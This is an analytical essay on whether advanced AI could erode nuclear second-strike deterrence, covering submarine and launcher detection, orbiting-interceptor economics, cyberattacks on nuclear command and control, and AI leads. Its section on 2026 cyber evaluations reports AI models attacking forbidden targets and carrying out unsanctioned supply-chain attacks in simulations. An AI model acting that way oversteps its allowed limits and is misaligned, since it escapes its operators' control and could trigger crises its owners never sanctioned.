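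Suppose an attacker wanted to cover 50 million square kilometres of ocean with drones. If each drone could detect a submarine within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need about 640,000 of them. At a hypothetical price of $1 million each, they would cost $640 billion. If quieter submarines cut the detection range to 1 kilometre, the attacker would need 16 million drones, at a cost of $16 trillion. Both fleets are physically possible, but the second is far beyond any present defence budget. If the price per drone fell a hundredfold, the larger fleet would cost $160 billion, which a large state could afford. The drones would still need power and a way to report, and a rival would surely notice millions of them arriving.

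Neutrino detection shows how hard a physical limit can be to overcome. Neutrinos pass through almost anything, so a submarine can't shield the ones its reactor emits, which Pimpale puts at perhaps 10¹⁸ per second, but they also pass through detectors. At standard interaction rates, a detector the size of Japan's Super-Kamiokande, which holds about 50,000 tons of water, would register roughly one neutrino from a submarine 100 kilometres away every six weeks, amid those from civilian power reactors. Pimpale hopes that a newer method could improve detection ten-thousandfold. Even then, a five-ton detector at the same distance would register only about one of the submarine's neutrinos every six weeks. He also mentions a quantum effect that might make detectors vastly smaller, but he doesn't know whether it is physically possible.

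Super-powerful AI might settle questions like that one much faster than human physicists could, and it might find a method that nobody has thought of. Such a discovery is the least predictable way AI could help find submarines. Nobody can rule it out, but a government can't plan a strike around an effect that hasn't been discovered. The least speculative of the known methods for searching the open ocean is to put huge numbers of sensors close to where submarines might be.

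Physics protects mobile launchers much less than it protects submarines. A state could continuously watch every uncovered road in a rival's territory, and the United States and China could already afford to do so. The launchers' safety therefore depends on whether the defender can cover roads and build decoys for less than the attacker must spend to see through them. MacDonald estimates that the defender has a wide cost advantage, but this depends on the price of satellites, which AI might reduce. Even if satellites became cheaper, a roof over a road would still block their view.

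## Could AI make missile defence good enough?

If a disarming strike missed a submarine or a few mobile launchers, the attacker would have to shoot down any missiles those fired. Among the three largest nuclear powers, only the United States has a nationwide defence against long-range missiles, and it is small. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) lists 44 ground-based interceptors, which the United States built to stop missiles from North Korea and Iran, not from Russia or China.

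Pimpale gives each of these interceptors a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If their misses are independent, firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96 percent. But the 44 interceptors would then be enough for only 11 warheads, and a single surviving submarine could fire dozens. The chance of stopping all 11 would be 63 percent.

### Three chances to stop a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, divides the flight into three phases.

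In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines are burning and the missile is a single large target with a bright exhaust plume. It hasn't yet released its warheads or any decoys. But an interceptor must already be close to the launch site to reach the missile in time. A late hit may also leave the warhead intact, so that it falls short of its target and explodes elsewhere along the route.

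The midcourse phase, when the warheads coast through space, lasts 20 to 30 minutes. Today's American interceptors work in this phase. They have more time, but with no air to slow objects down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI might get better at telling them apart, but if the warhead is inside a balloon just like the empty ones, the software may have no difference to detect. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead.

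In the terminal phase, the atmosphere slows the decoys, which exposes the warheads. But this phase lasts less than a minute, so each battery of interceptors can protect only a small area. The American Sprint missile, designed for this task in the 1960s, reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds, but a large city might still have needed several batteries.

### Why orbiting interceptors must be so numerous

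Interceptors on ships or on the ground can't be based close enough to launch sites deep inside Russia or China to hit a missile in its boost phase, so designers have turned to space. In 1987, President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme produced a plan called Brilliant Pebbles, for about 10,000 small orbiting interceptors that would ram missiles as they climbed. The government scaled it down, then cancelled it in 1993.

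Interceptors in low orbit circle the earth while it turns beneath them, so at any moment most of them are out of range of a given launch site. Engineers call the ratio of the whole constellation to the interceptors within range the absentee ratio.

North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 shows how large this ratio can be. Its engines burn for about 170 seconds. Lamb and colleagues assume that satellites need 30 seconds to detect it and 15 more to work out where to aim. An interceptor fired 45 seconds after the missile's launch has to hit it by about 165 seconds, so at 4 kilometres per second the interceptor can travel at most 480 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about one five-hundredth of the area the satellites pass over. Because interceptors also need time to accelerate and their circles must overlap to avoid gaps, Lamb and colleagues estimate that the United States would need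 at least 1,600 to be sure of having one in range of a single Hwasong-18.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses this estimate to say that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to "reliably destroy" one Hwasong-18. The original claim is weaker, because having an interceptor in range doesn't guarantee a hit. Lamb and colleagues also assume that North Korea uses no countermeasures, that the system leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended, and that the decision to fire takes no time. Allowing 30 seconds for that decision raises the estimate to 3,600 interceptors.

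AI could help directly by shortening the delay before interceptors fire. If better software cut it from 45 seconds to 15, each interceptor could travel up to 600 kilometres, and about 1,000 would be enough. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) warns that a 15-second delay leaves practically no time for a decision. The system might then fire at a peaceful space launch.

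Stopping ten missiles launched together from one area would require ten interceptors in range at once. That would take a constellation of about 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 if the defender needs 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. Missiles launched at least 200 seconds apart are much easier to stop, because other interceptors move into range between launches.

### Could AI reverse the cost-exchange ratio?

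The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a rival can defeat the defence by building more missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this by automating most of the design, testing and administration that make military hardware expensive. If one side's interceptors then cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building more interceptors would make sense.

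His main evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is mostly the cost of building and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's level. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

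Pimpale thinks production costs could also fall a lot, because they include engineers' salaries and expensive components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the difference pays for research and testing.

The accounts show that these companies do a lot of work that AI might automate, but they don't show that an interceptor could cost $100,000. Pimpale derives that price from an official estimate of $1.6 billion for several thousand Brilliant Pebbles interceptors, or about $1 million each in today's money. Stein and colleagues point out that the government's 1991 figures listed a separate $3.9 billion for project management, contract fees and similar costs. The $1 million therefore excludes much of the administration that AI could eliminate, so most of the tenfold saving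 would have to come from the hardware.

Pimpale also cites an index by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his co-authors, which gives aerospace manufacturing an AI-exposure score of 0.519. This is in the 70th percentile of industries, close to real estate. Exposure measures how much an industry's work overlaps with what AI can do, not how much cheaper its products would become. Real estate's score, for example, doesn't imply that houses will soon cost a tenth as much. An AI that could also run factories might cut production costs much further, but Pimpale's forecast doesn't rely on that.

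### What it would cost to stop ten missiles

If each interceptor costs $100,000, Pimpale's illustrative figure, the 1,600 needed to stop one Hwasong-18 would cost $160 million, compared with $1 million for the missile. Ten missiles launched together would cost $10 million and require 16,000 interceptors, which would cost $1.6 billion. The defence would cost 160 times as much as the missiles, even though each interceptor costs a tenth as much as a missile.

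Both of Pimpale's prices are probably too low. Lamb and colleagues put an ICBM at about $20 million, based on the American Minuteman III, which would reduce the ratio to 8 to 1. But the $100,000 interceptor price excludes launch into orbit, which Pimpale expects to add about another $100,000. The table's last row uses prices closer to today's, with $1.3 million for an interceptor, which is Stein and colleagues' best case, and about $2.5 million to launch the 600 kilograms that Lamb and colleagues' figures imply for each interceptor and its satellite.

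| Price of each interceptor | One missile (1,600 interceptors) | Ten together (16,000) | Ten together, with 30 seconds to decide (36,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, without launch | $160 million | $1.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $200,000, with launch | $320 million | $3.2 billion | $7.2 billion |
| $3.8 million, with launch | $6.1 billion | $61 billion | $137 billion |

Even the last row may be optimistic. Stein and colleagues consider a cost of $1.3 million unlikely, since the part of today's ground-based interceptor that hits the warhead alone costs about $60 million. Satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, so the owner would have to replace about a fifth of them every year.

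AI therefore seems unlikely to reverse the cost-exchange ratio for orbiting interceptors. To match a $20 million missile, each of the 1,600 interceptors would have to cost no more than $12,500 including launch, and Pimpale's figure for launch alone is eight times that.

His argument works better for ground-based interceptors, which don't have an absentee problem. He thinks AI could reduce the price of each one from $70 million to about $3 million, excluding the silos. Firing four at one warhead would then cost $12 million, less than the missile that carried it. But if the warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, firing four at every object would cost $120 million. AI's ability to identify decoys therefore matters more than its ability to build interceptors cheaply.

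### A full arsenal and a few survivors

An intact arsenal could overwhelm either kind of defence. SOFX's *Defense Intelligence Agency Releases Missile Threat Assessment to U.S. Homeland* gives American intelligence estimates of about 400 Chinese and 350 Russian ICBMs. DIA (2025), the agency's own chart, also lists up to 72 Chinese and 192 Russian missiles on submarines. China has 110 silos in its Hami field alone. If each held a missile like the Hwasong-18 and China launched them all together, the United States would need about 176,000 orbiting interceptors to stop them.

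A disarming strike would change this by leaving the defence few missiles to stop. If the defence stops each warhead with probability 0.99 and its failures are independent, it has an 82 percent chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 20, but a 0.2 percent chance in an attack of 600.

The strike would also change the cost-exchange ratio, because the rival would have to pay for missiles that don't survive. If each missile costs $20 million and only one in twenty survives, the rival must spend $400 million for each additional survivor. The 1,600 interceptors needed to stop that survivor would cost roughly the same, $320 million at Pimpale's price including launch. At $3.8 million per interceptor, the attacker would still spend about 15 times as much as its rival. But a rich state might accept that, since the United States could afford $137 billion spread over several years.

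Pimpale proposes 100,000 orbiting interceptors, costing about $20 billion, and expects them to face a few scattered launchers. Scattered missiles are easier to stop than a submarine's, which all start from the same place, because interceptors over different regions can deal with them. Pimpale assumes that a submarine would fire about one missile a minute, but in 1991 a Soviet submarine launched 16 in under four minutes. If the missiles' motors burned for as long as a Hwasong-18's, stopping such a salvo could take about 26,000 interceptors, or 58,000 if the defender needed time to decide whether to fire. Pimpale's 100,000 would be enough if the interceptors worked and the rival had not adapted its missiles.

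### How a rival could defeat the interceptors

The most effective adaptation may be a missile that burns faster. Stein and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that an ICBM could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. If interceptors still needed 45 seconds before they could fire, they would have about 50 seconds to reach it, and the United States would need about six times as many interceptors. A report to an American government panel in the 1980s reportedly found that a 60-second burn was possible by giving up less than a fifth of the payload. An interceptor would then have about 10 seconds and, because it would still be accelerating, could travel only about 5 kilometres, a problem that cheaper interceptors would not solve.

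The case for orbiting interceptors depends heavily on a missile's burn time. In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed system of such interceptors, would be cost-effective against the Soviet SS-18, a large missile with up to ten warheads. They assumed that the missile would take about 600 seconds to release them all. Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's engines burn for only about 250 seconds, and note that most missiles start releasing warheads and decoys well under 100 seconds after their engines stop. An interceptor that reached the missile near the end of the 600 seconds could destroy the last warhead but not the nine already released.

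Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a co-chair of the American Physical Society study, lists other countermeasures with her colleagues. North Korea could launch decoy rockets alongside the real ones, release the warhead while the last stage is still burning, or make the upper stages swerve. The list includes only methods that states have deployed in the past 60 years and that North Korea could probably copy. Lamb and colleagues expect American defences against North Korea to remain weak for the next 15 years, partly because nobody has solved the problem of midcourse countermeasures. They didn't consider super-powerful AI, but their conclusion covers an arsenal of only about ten missiles.

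A rival could also attack the satellites. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Stein and colleagues, estimated that small ground-launched anti-satellite weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. Pimpale replies that a rival that had just suffered a disarming strike would have few such weapons left and would struggle to coordinate them. This is plausible for weapons on the rival's territory. But American officials say Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in low orbit, which could disable many satellites at once and would already be in space when the strike came. A rival might also attack the first interceptors as they were launched, before the constellation was complete. Whether it could respond in time would depend on the size of the AI lead held by the state building the constellation.

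### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is already trying to build orbiting interceptors as part of the missile defence system now called Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered on 27 January 2025. The system is meant to defend against Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones. Congress then identified close to $24 billion for it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*. Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, said that by August 2026 the Pentagon had committed 90 percent of the programme's funding (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026).

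Trump first put the total cost at $175 billion. The Pentagon now estimates about $185 billion over ten years, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Romanian news site Gândul. The Congressional Budget Office, which is independent of the Pentagon, estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years, according to ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Says China Recently Tested Space Weapon* (2026). That averages about $60 billion a year, compared with about $18.5 billion in the Pentagon's estimate.

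The orbiting interceptors could account for more than $700 billion of the budget office's total, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian-language site The Insider. Guetlein has said he will drop them if they prove too expensive. In April 2026, the Space Force announced contracts with 12 companies to develop prototypes, for which it has $3.2 billion. It has since removed several companies from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from developing the software that would control the interceptors, and Firefly, one of the two companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, from the work on launching them from satellites. Anduril and Lockheed Martin are among those still competing.

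Tests so far have not shown that an orbiting interceptor can hit a missile. Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*, reports that the two companies ran ground tests in August. Golden Dome's first large-scale tests checked its command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). China may be further along in one respect, because Reuters' sources said it tried in late October to hit a ground-launched missile with an interceptor from a satellite. They did not know whether it succeeded.

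The Trump administration has estimated that Golden Dome will take three years to build. Lamb and colleagues expect the orbiting interceptors alone to take a decade or more. Pimpale allows three to five years for a state with a large AI lead. He concedes that AI may help much less with mass production than with design, because factories depend on practical knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Weapons that don't arrive by missile

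Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear weapon that arrived some other way. Russia says it has built Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo about 80 feet long that could cross an ocean and explode off a coastal city. Pimpale doubts that it is a serious threat because nobody outside Russia has verified what it can do, it can reach only coastal targets, and a disarming strike would probably destroy most of the submarines that carry it. He thinks sonar near major ports could detect any Poseidon that was still launched in time for ordinary torpedoes to destroy it.

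Those torpedoes would struggle to intercept Poseidon if it can travel at 100 knots, as Russia claims, because they are slower and would have to meet it from ahead. But anything moving that fast underwater would be very loud, and slowing down to stay hidden would make it easier to catch. Russia could also leave some of these weapons on the seabed before a war, where an attacker would have to find them without engine noise to track.

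*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also mentions stealth bombers and nuclear devices that agents smuggle into the attacker's country. A bomb already hidden in an enemy city would survive a strike on its owner's territory, and no interceptor could stop it. But its owner would have to trust a few agents with it for years and risk war if the enemy found it. To deter an attack, the owner would also have to let the enemy know that such bombs might exist, and the enemy would then start looking for them.

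## Could AI stop the order to retaliate?

A hidden submarine still has to receive an order to fire. An attacker that could neither destroy the submarine nor rely on interceptors might try to block that order. It would have to disable the rival's nuclear command and control. In the United States, this consists of more than 150 separate systems, Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours.

These systems must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. Hays (2026) calls this the "always/never rule" in *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists study of the American network. The two demands conflict. Codes, locks and second opinions help prevent an unauthorised launch, but each must also work before a crew can retaliate, which gives an attacker one more thing to disrupt.

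### From warning to launch

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radars on the ground then track the missile. If an attacker blinded all of these sensors, the defender would learn of the attack only when the first warheads exploded, too late to launch on warning. It could still retaliate with whatever survived. Losing these sensors would be a disaster for a state that relies on silos, but much less serious for one with submarines at sea.

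Officers must then judge whether a warning is real. American officers look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, to guard against false alarms like the one in November 1979, when a training tape made a Soviet attack appear on warning screens. An attacker could exploit this caution by making one kind of sensor contradict the other. But the doubt would last only until the first explosion, so this too would threaten the defender's silos more than its submarines.

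Very few people can order a launch, and in the United States only the president can. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some submarine-launched missiles. To prevent the order, an attacker would have to kill or isolate the leader and everyone entitled to take over. States guard against this with backup command centres, airborne headquarters, and bunkers as deep as 700 metres. Sam Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker track the aircraft and mobile command posts. It would help much less against the deepest bunkers, which could probably survive a direct nuclear hit.

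The order is a short coded message. American commanders would send it by several routes at once, including satellites, ground stations and aircraft that can reach submerged submarines. A crew needs to receive it only once, so an attacker would have to block every route to every surviving crew. But many important American facilities are clustered around Washington, Colorado Springs and a few other places, which Hays identifies as a weakness.

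Finally, the crew has to check the order and carry it out. American procedures require two people to confirm it and act together. The procedures rely on codes, so a perfect AI imitation of the president's voice would not be enough to deceive the crew. Retaliation would fail at this point only if crews rejected a genuine order or their equipment didn't work. If the underground control centres for land-based missiles are out of action, operators in an aircraft can send the launch commands instead.

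An attacker needs to break only one essential link in this chain, but it has to defeat every backup at that link. Suppose retaliation after a first strike depends on three links: decision, transmission and launch. Each has three systems that could do the job, and the attacker has an even chance of disabling any one of them. If the systems fail independently, a whole link fails with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. The chance that at least one link fails is

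1 − (1 − 0.125)³ ≈ 0.33.

These numbers are invented, and they are for an arsenal simplified to a single weapon. A real attacker would have to stop every surviving crew, so its chances of success would be lower.

### The case for a cyberattack

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. Bombing a command post starts the war and warns the survivors, whereas malicious software could be in place long before the war, then block orders or corrupt warning data in many places at once. A cyberattack also needs no new satellites or missile factories, so a sudden advance in AI could affect this part of a disarming strike sooner than the others.

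The most dramatic version is the "splendid first cyber strike" that Jim Mitre described to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The strike would take away the victim's ability to hack back, although the phrase sounds like a claim about nuclear weapons. The fuller quotation in The Washington Times (2025) describes a strike that "completely disables a retaliatory cyber strike". Stopping the victim from firing nuclear missiles would be harder, because nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected that any state has.

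Winter-Levy's first objection is that these networks have backups that use different software and radio frequencies, and that some parts may not be digital. Without this separation, the backups could share a flaw. If one attack disabled either all three systems at a link or none of them, the attacker's chance of success in the example above would rise from 33 to 88 percent. To gain about as much against independent systems, the attacker would have to raise its odds against each one from 50 to 80 percent.

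Old equipment provides some of this separation. The American missile force used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. But Hays warns that the United States is replacing analogue parts with digital ones, and that connections between old and new equipment create openings for hackers.

The attacker would also have to keep its access until the day of the strike. If the defender had a 5 percent chance of discovering the intrusion each month, the attacker would have a 29 percent chance of staying undetected for two years. A defender that found the intrusion would probably put its forces on alert and might fire first.

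The attacker also can't rehearse against the real network, because a rehearsal could look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model, whose accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about a highly secret system. The defender can rehearse on its own equipment. Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* reports that in September 2026 operators in a Navy aircraft sent test commands to missile sites in Montana to check the airborne backup. The Air Force runs such launch tests about twice a year. They show that the backup works under ordinary conditions, but not that it would work under attack.

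The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, shows that a determined attacker can overcome some of these obstacles. It reached the control computers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, and probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, reportedly tested it on similar machines first. But they had months to do the damage and could release improved versions, and Iran replaced the lost centrifuges. An attack on nuclear command would have to work almost everywhere, within minutes, on the first attempt.

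Superhuman AI could improve the attacker's chances by finding flaws that no human had noticed and hiding the intrusion better. It might also build a good model of the rival's network from small amounts of stolen information. But it could not be sure the model was right without testing it against the real network, and each test would risk discovery.

### What the AI tests of 2026 measured

AI systems can already break into some ordinary computer networks without human help. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed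 an average of 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two years before the Mythos test, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Small improvements in reliability could make much longer attacks possible. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a success rate of 3 in 10 would mean the model completed each step about 96 percent of the time. At that rate, it would complete a 100-step attack only about 2 percent of the time. If it failed a tenth as often at each step, it would complete the 100-step attack about 69 percent of the time.

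On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" cybersecurity rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped the protective barrier around a web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results are specific enough to take seriously.

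All of these tests differ greatly from an attack on a nuclear command system. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside. In a second simulation, which included industrial control equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network. OpenAI had its own copies of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, but no rival has a complete copy of the American or Russian command network. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs had no consequences, whereas one failure inside a real nuclear network might expose the whole operation.

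A government would also have to keep its AI within the limits of the operation. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to attack forbidden targets in tests where an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56 percent of the time. But in simulations the AI Security Institute reported on 28 September, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other systems use, more often than previous OpenAI models. A model that did this on a rival's military networks could start a nuclear crisis its owner didn't want.

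The same tools can strengthen the defence. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during one of its tests, and OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, said in a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks that the Pentagon is already bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Defenders have full access to their own systems and can search them without hiding, as an intruder must. But they also have to repair the flaws they find, and the rigorous certification process that Hays describes for American nuclear command equipment could make repairs much slower than discoveries. A defender with much weaker AI than its rival may also never find the flaws that matter.

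### Retaliation without a government

Even an attacker that killed a country's leaders and cut its communications might not prevent retaliation. Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's missile submarines. A captain who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain opens the letter and reads the prime minister's instructions. The arrangement works because British crews do not need a code from London to fire. So even after cutting off London's communications, an attacker would have to convince the submarine's crew that Britain was still functioning.

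A letter may tell the captain not to retaliate, and only the prime minister who wrote it knows what it says. That uncertainty is still a strong deterrent. Suppose an attacker could destroy everything except one British submarine and thought there was an even chance that its letter ordered retaliation. By Tan's formula, attacking would make sense only if the prize were worth at least as much as everything the attacker would lose in retaliation. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry similar letters.

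The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says it was designed to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. Most published accounts describe it as only partly automatic. In these accounts, leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a protected bunker could order the launch. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders can't confirm how it works today.

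With either arrangement, losing communications after a nuclear attack becomes a possible reason to fire. An attacker that cut every link to the capital might therefore trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent. But the defender also accepts a greater risk of a mistaken launch, since a captain or duty officer could misread the situation. The more automatic the system, the more that risk depends on software and sensors, which a hacker could try to fool.

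### What a delay would be worth

Winter-Levy suggests a less ambitious use of cyberattack, to delay retaliation. Delay would most endanger missiles in silos. If a state has 25 minutes of warning and needs 12 to confirm the attack and decide, then another 5 to launch, it has 8 minutes to spare. A 10-minute disruption would therefore keep its missiles in their silos until the enemy's warheads arrived. In the earlier example of 200 silos, that could leave it with about two missiles instead of 200.

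Delay would help the attacker much less against submarines. Twenty of the hunters described earlier, searching 500,000 square kilometres, would have about a 9 percent chance of finding a submarine during one extra day. If five submarines were hiding in separate areas of that size, each with twenty hunters after it, the chance of finding all five in a day would be less than one in 100,000. Mobile launchers fall in between. A delay could allow the attacker to destroy them if they were still in their garrisons, but once they had scattered, the attacker would have to find them and strike again.

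Disruption could also make missile defence easier by spreading out the retaliation. If crews received their orders at different times and fired ten missiles over half an hour instead of all at once, the attacker might need about 1,600 orbiting interceptors instead of 16,000. This would not work against a single submarine, whose captain can fire many missiles within minutes of receiving one order.

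The attacker would have to know in advance roughly how long the disruption would last. If it planned on an hour and the defender restored communications in ten minutes, the defender might be able to launch before the attacker's warheads landed.

### How far AI has entered nuclear command

By late 2026, the United States was using AI around its nuclear command system but had not publicly given it a role in the decision to launch. Scharre and Depp say that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Hays reports that Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, is exploring how AI could speed up human decisions. The command is also inviting companies and universities to join an "NC3 Innovation Alliance", according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*.

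The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the change is already further along. Drawing on government documents and contracts, it describes AI in "left of launch" work, which means predicting an enemy launch and finding ways to prevent it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an intelligence system can help plan an attack on a rival's weapons or communications without belonging to nuclear command, and the rival may not care which part of the Pentagon owns it.

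Few specialists want to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American official Chris McGuire calls that idea "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve early warning. He would bar AI only from the decision to use the weapons. That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a president with a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on the warning system, and AI in that system could influence the decision.

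### Promises of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the American commitment because it did not mention the information behind the decision. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on nuclear policy in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement. He said the two governments had put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting, which was still unusual for China.

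President Donald Trump and Xi discussed the wider military use of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

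These promises concern who may order an attack, but they would not stop a state from using AI to break into a rival's command network if a human approved the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals from a group of American and Chinese security experts that address this risk more directly. They would put nuclear systems off limits, require human control over major cyberattacks, and set up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the experts worry that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was behind it.

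A hotline could help with an accident, because the government responsible would have a strong reason to admit it. A ban on hacking nuclear networks would be hard to enforce, because neither side would let the other inspect its command system for intruders, and the intrusions most useful for a first strike would be the ones the victim had not found.

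## Would an AI lead outrun a rival's countermeasures?

A rival could answer many AI-enabled threats to its arsenal with decoys, road netting, faster-burning missiles or backup communications, but it would need time to put them in place. An AI that improved weapons faster than the rival could adapt might therefore succeed where earlier advances failed.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived partly through luck but mainly because technology advanced slowly. Intercontinental missiles, multiple warheads and hydrogen bombs each arrived gradually enough for the other side to adjust. The essay considers what would have happened if the United States had acquired a fully developed ICBM in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could spread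 its weapons across more kinds of launcher, and the Soviet Union to strike before that attack came. In reality, the first ICBMs were few, inaccurate and slow to prepare for launch, and by the time better ones arrived, both countries had missiles at sea.

A head start doesn't always lead to an attack, though, as American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 showed.

### Could a lead of months be decisive?

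Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to bring the kind of sudden jump the essay imagines. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that billions of automated scientists will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq, with the world's fourth-largest army, had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

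He thinks such an advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces from inside the country, and robot factories would build huge numbers of interceptors. If AI progress became fast enough, he finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI.

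A state with an AI lead of years could build new weapons, but one with a lead of only months would have to rely mostly on software and small numbers of weapons. Aschenbrenner suggests that a state with a short lead could use hacking that shuts down the rival's forces, drones that threaten to kill all its leaders, and new biological weapons. The drones might kill Britain's leaders without stopping a submarine captain from opening the letter of last resort, and a biological attack would not reach crews already at sea. Hacking could stop the order to retaliate, but it would have to work almost everywhere on the first attempt.

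The Gulf War is also a weak comparison. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's lead was in equipment its armies already owned and knew how to use. Even so, the coalition took more than five months to assemble its forces, then bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground attack.

Goldstein and Salib reply that Aschenbrenner could be right, but they suspect that nuclear arsenals may resist AI partly because the weapons are primitive. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, ICBMs can work with 1950s technology, and the weapons are not connected to a network that an outsider could hack. Goldstein and Salib also expect threatened states to harden their arsenals. The United States could give more people the authority to order a launch, so that killing the president would achieve less. Another state might build a system that launches automatically unless it receives a coded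 stop signal at regular intervals.

Simplicity protects a weapon from hackers, but an attacker can still find and destroy it. Hardening only helps a state that has time to do it, and Aschenbrenner doubts there would be enough. However, a frightened government might give more officers launch authority within weeks, since that needs no new factories. This would also make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

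### How long would the window stay open?

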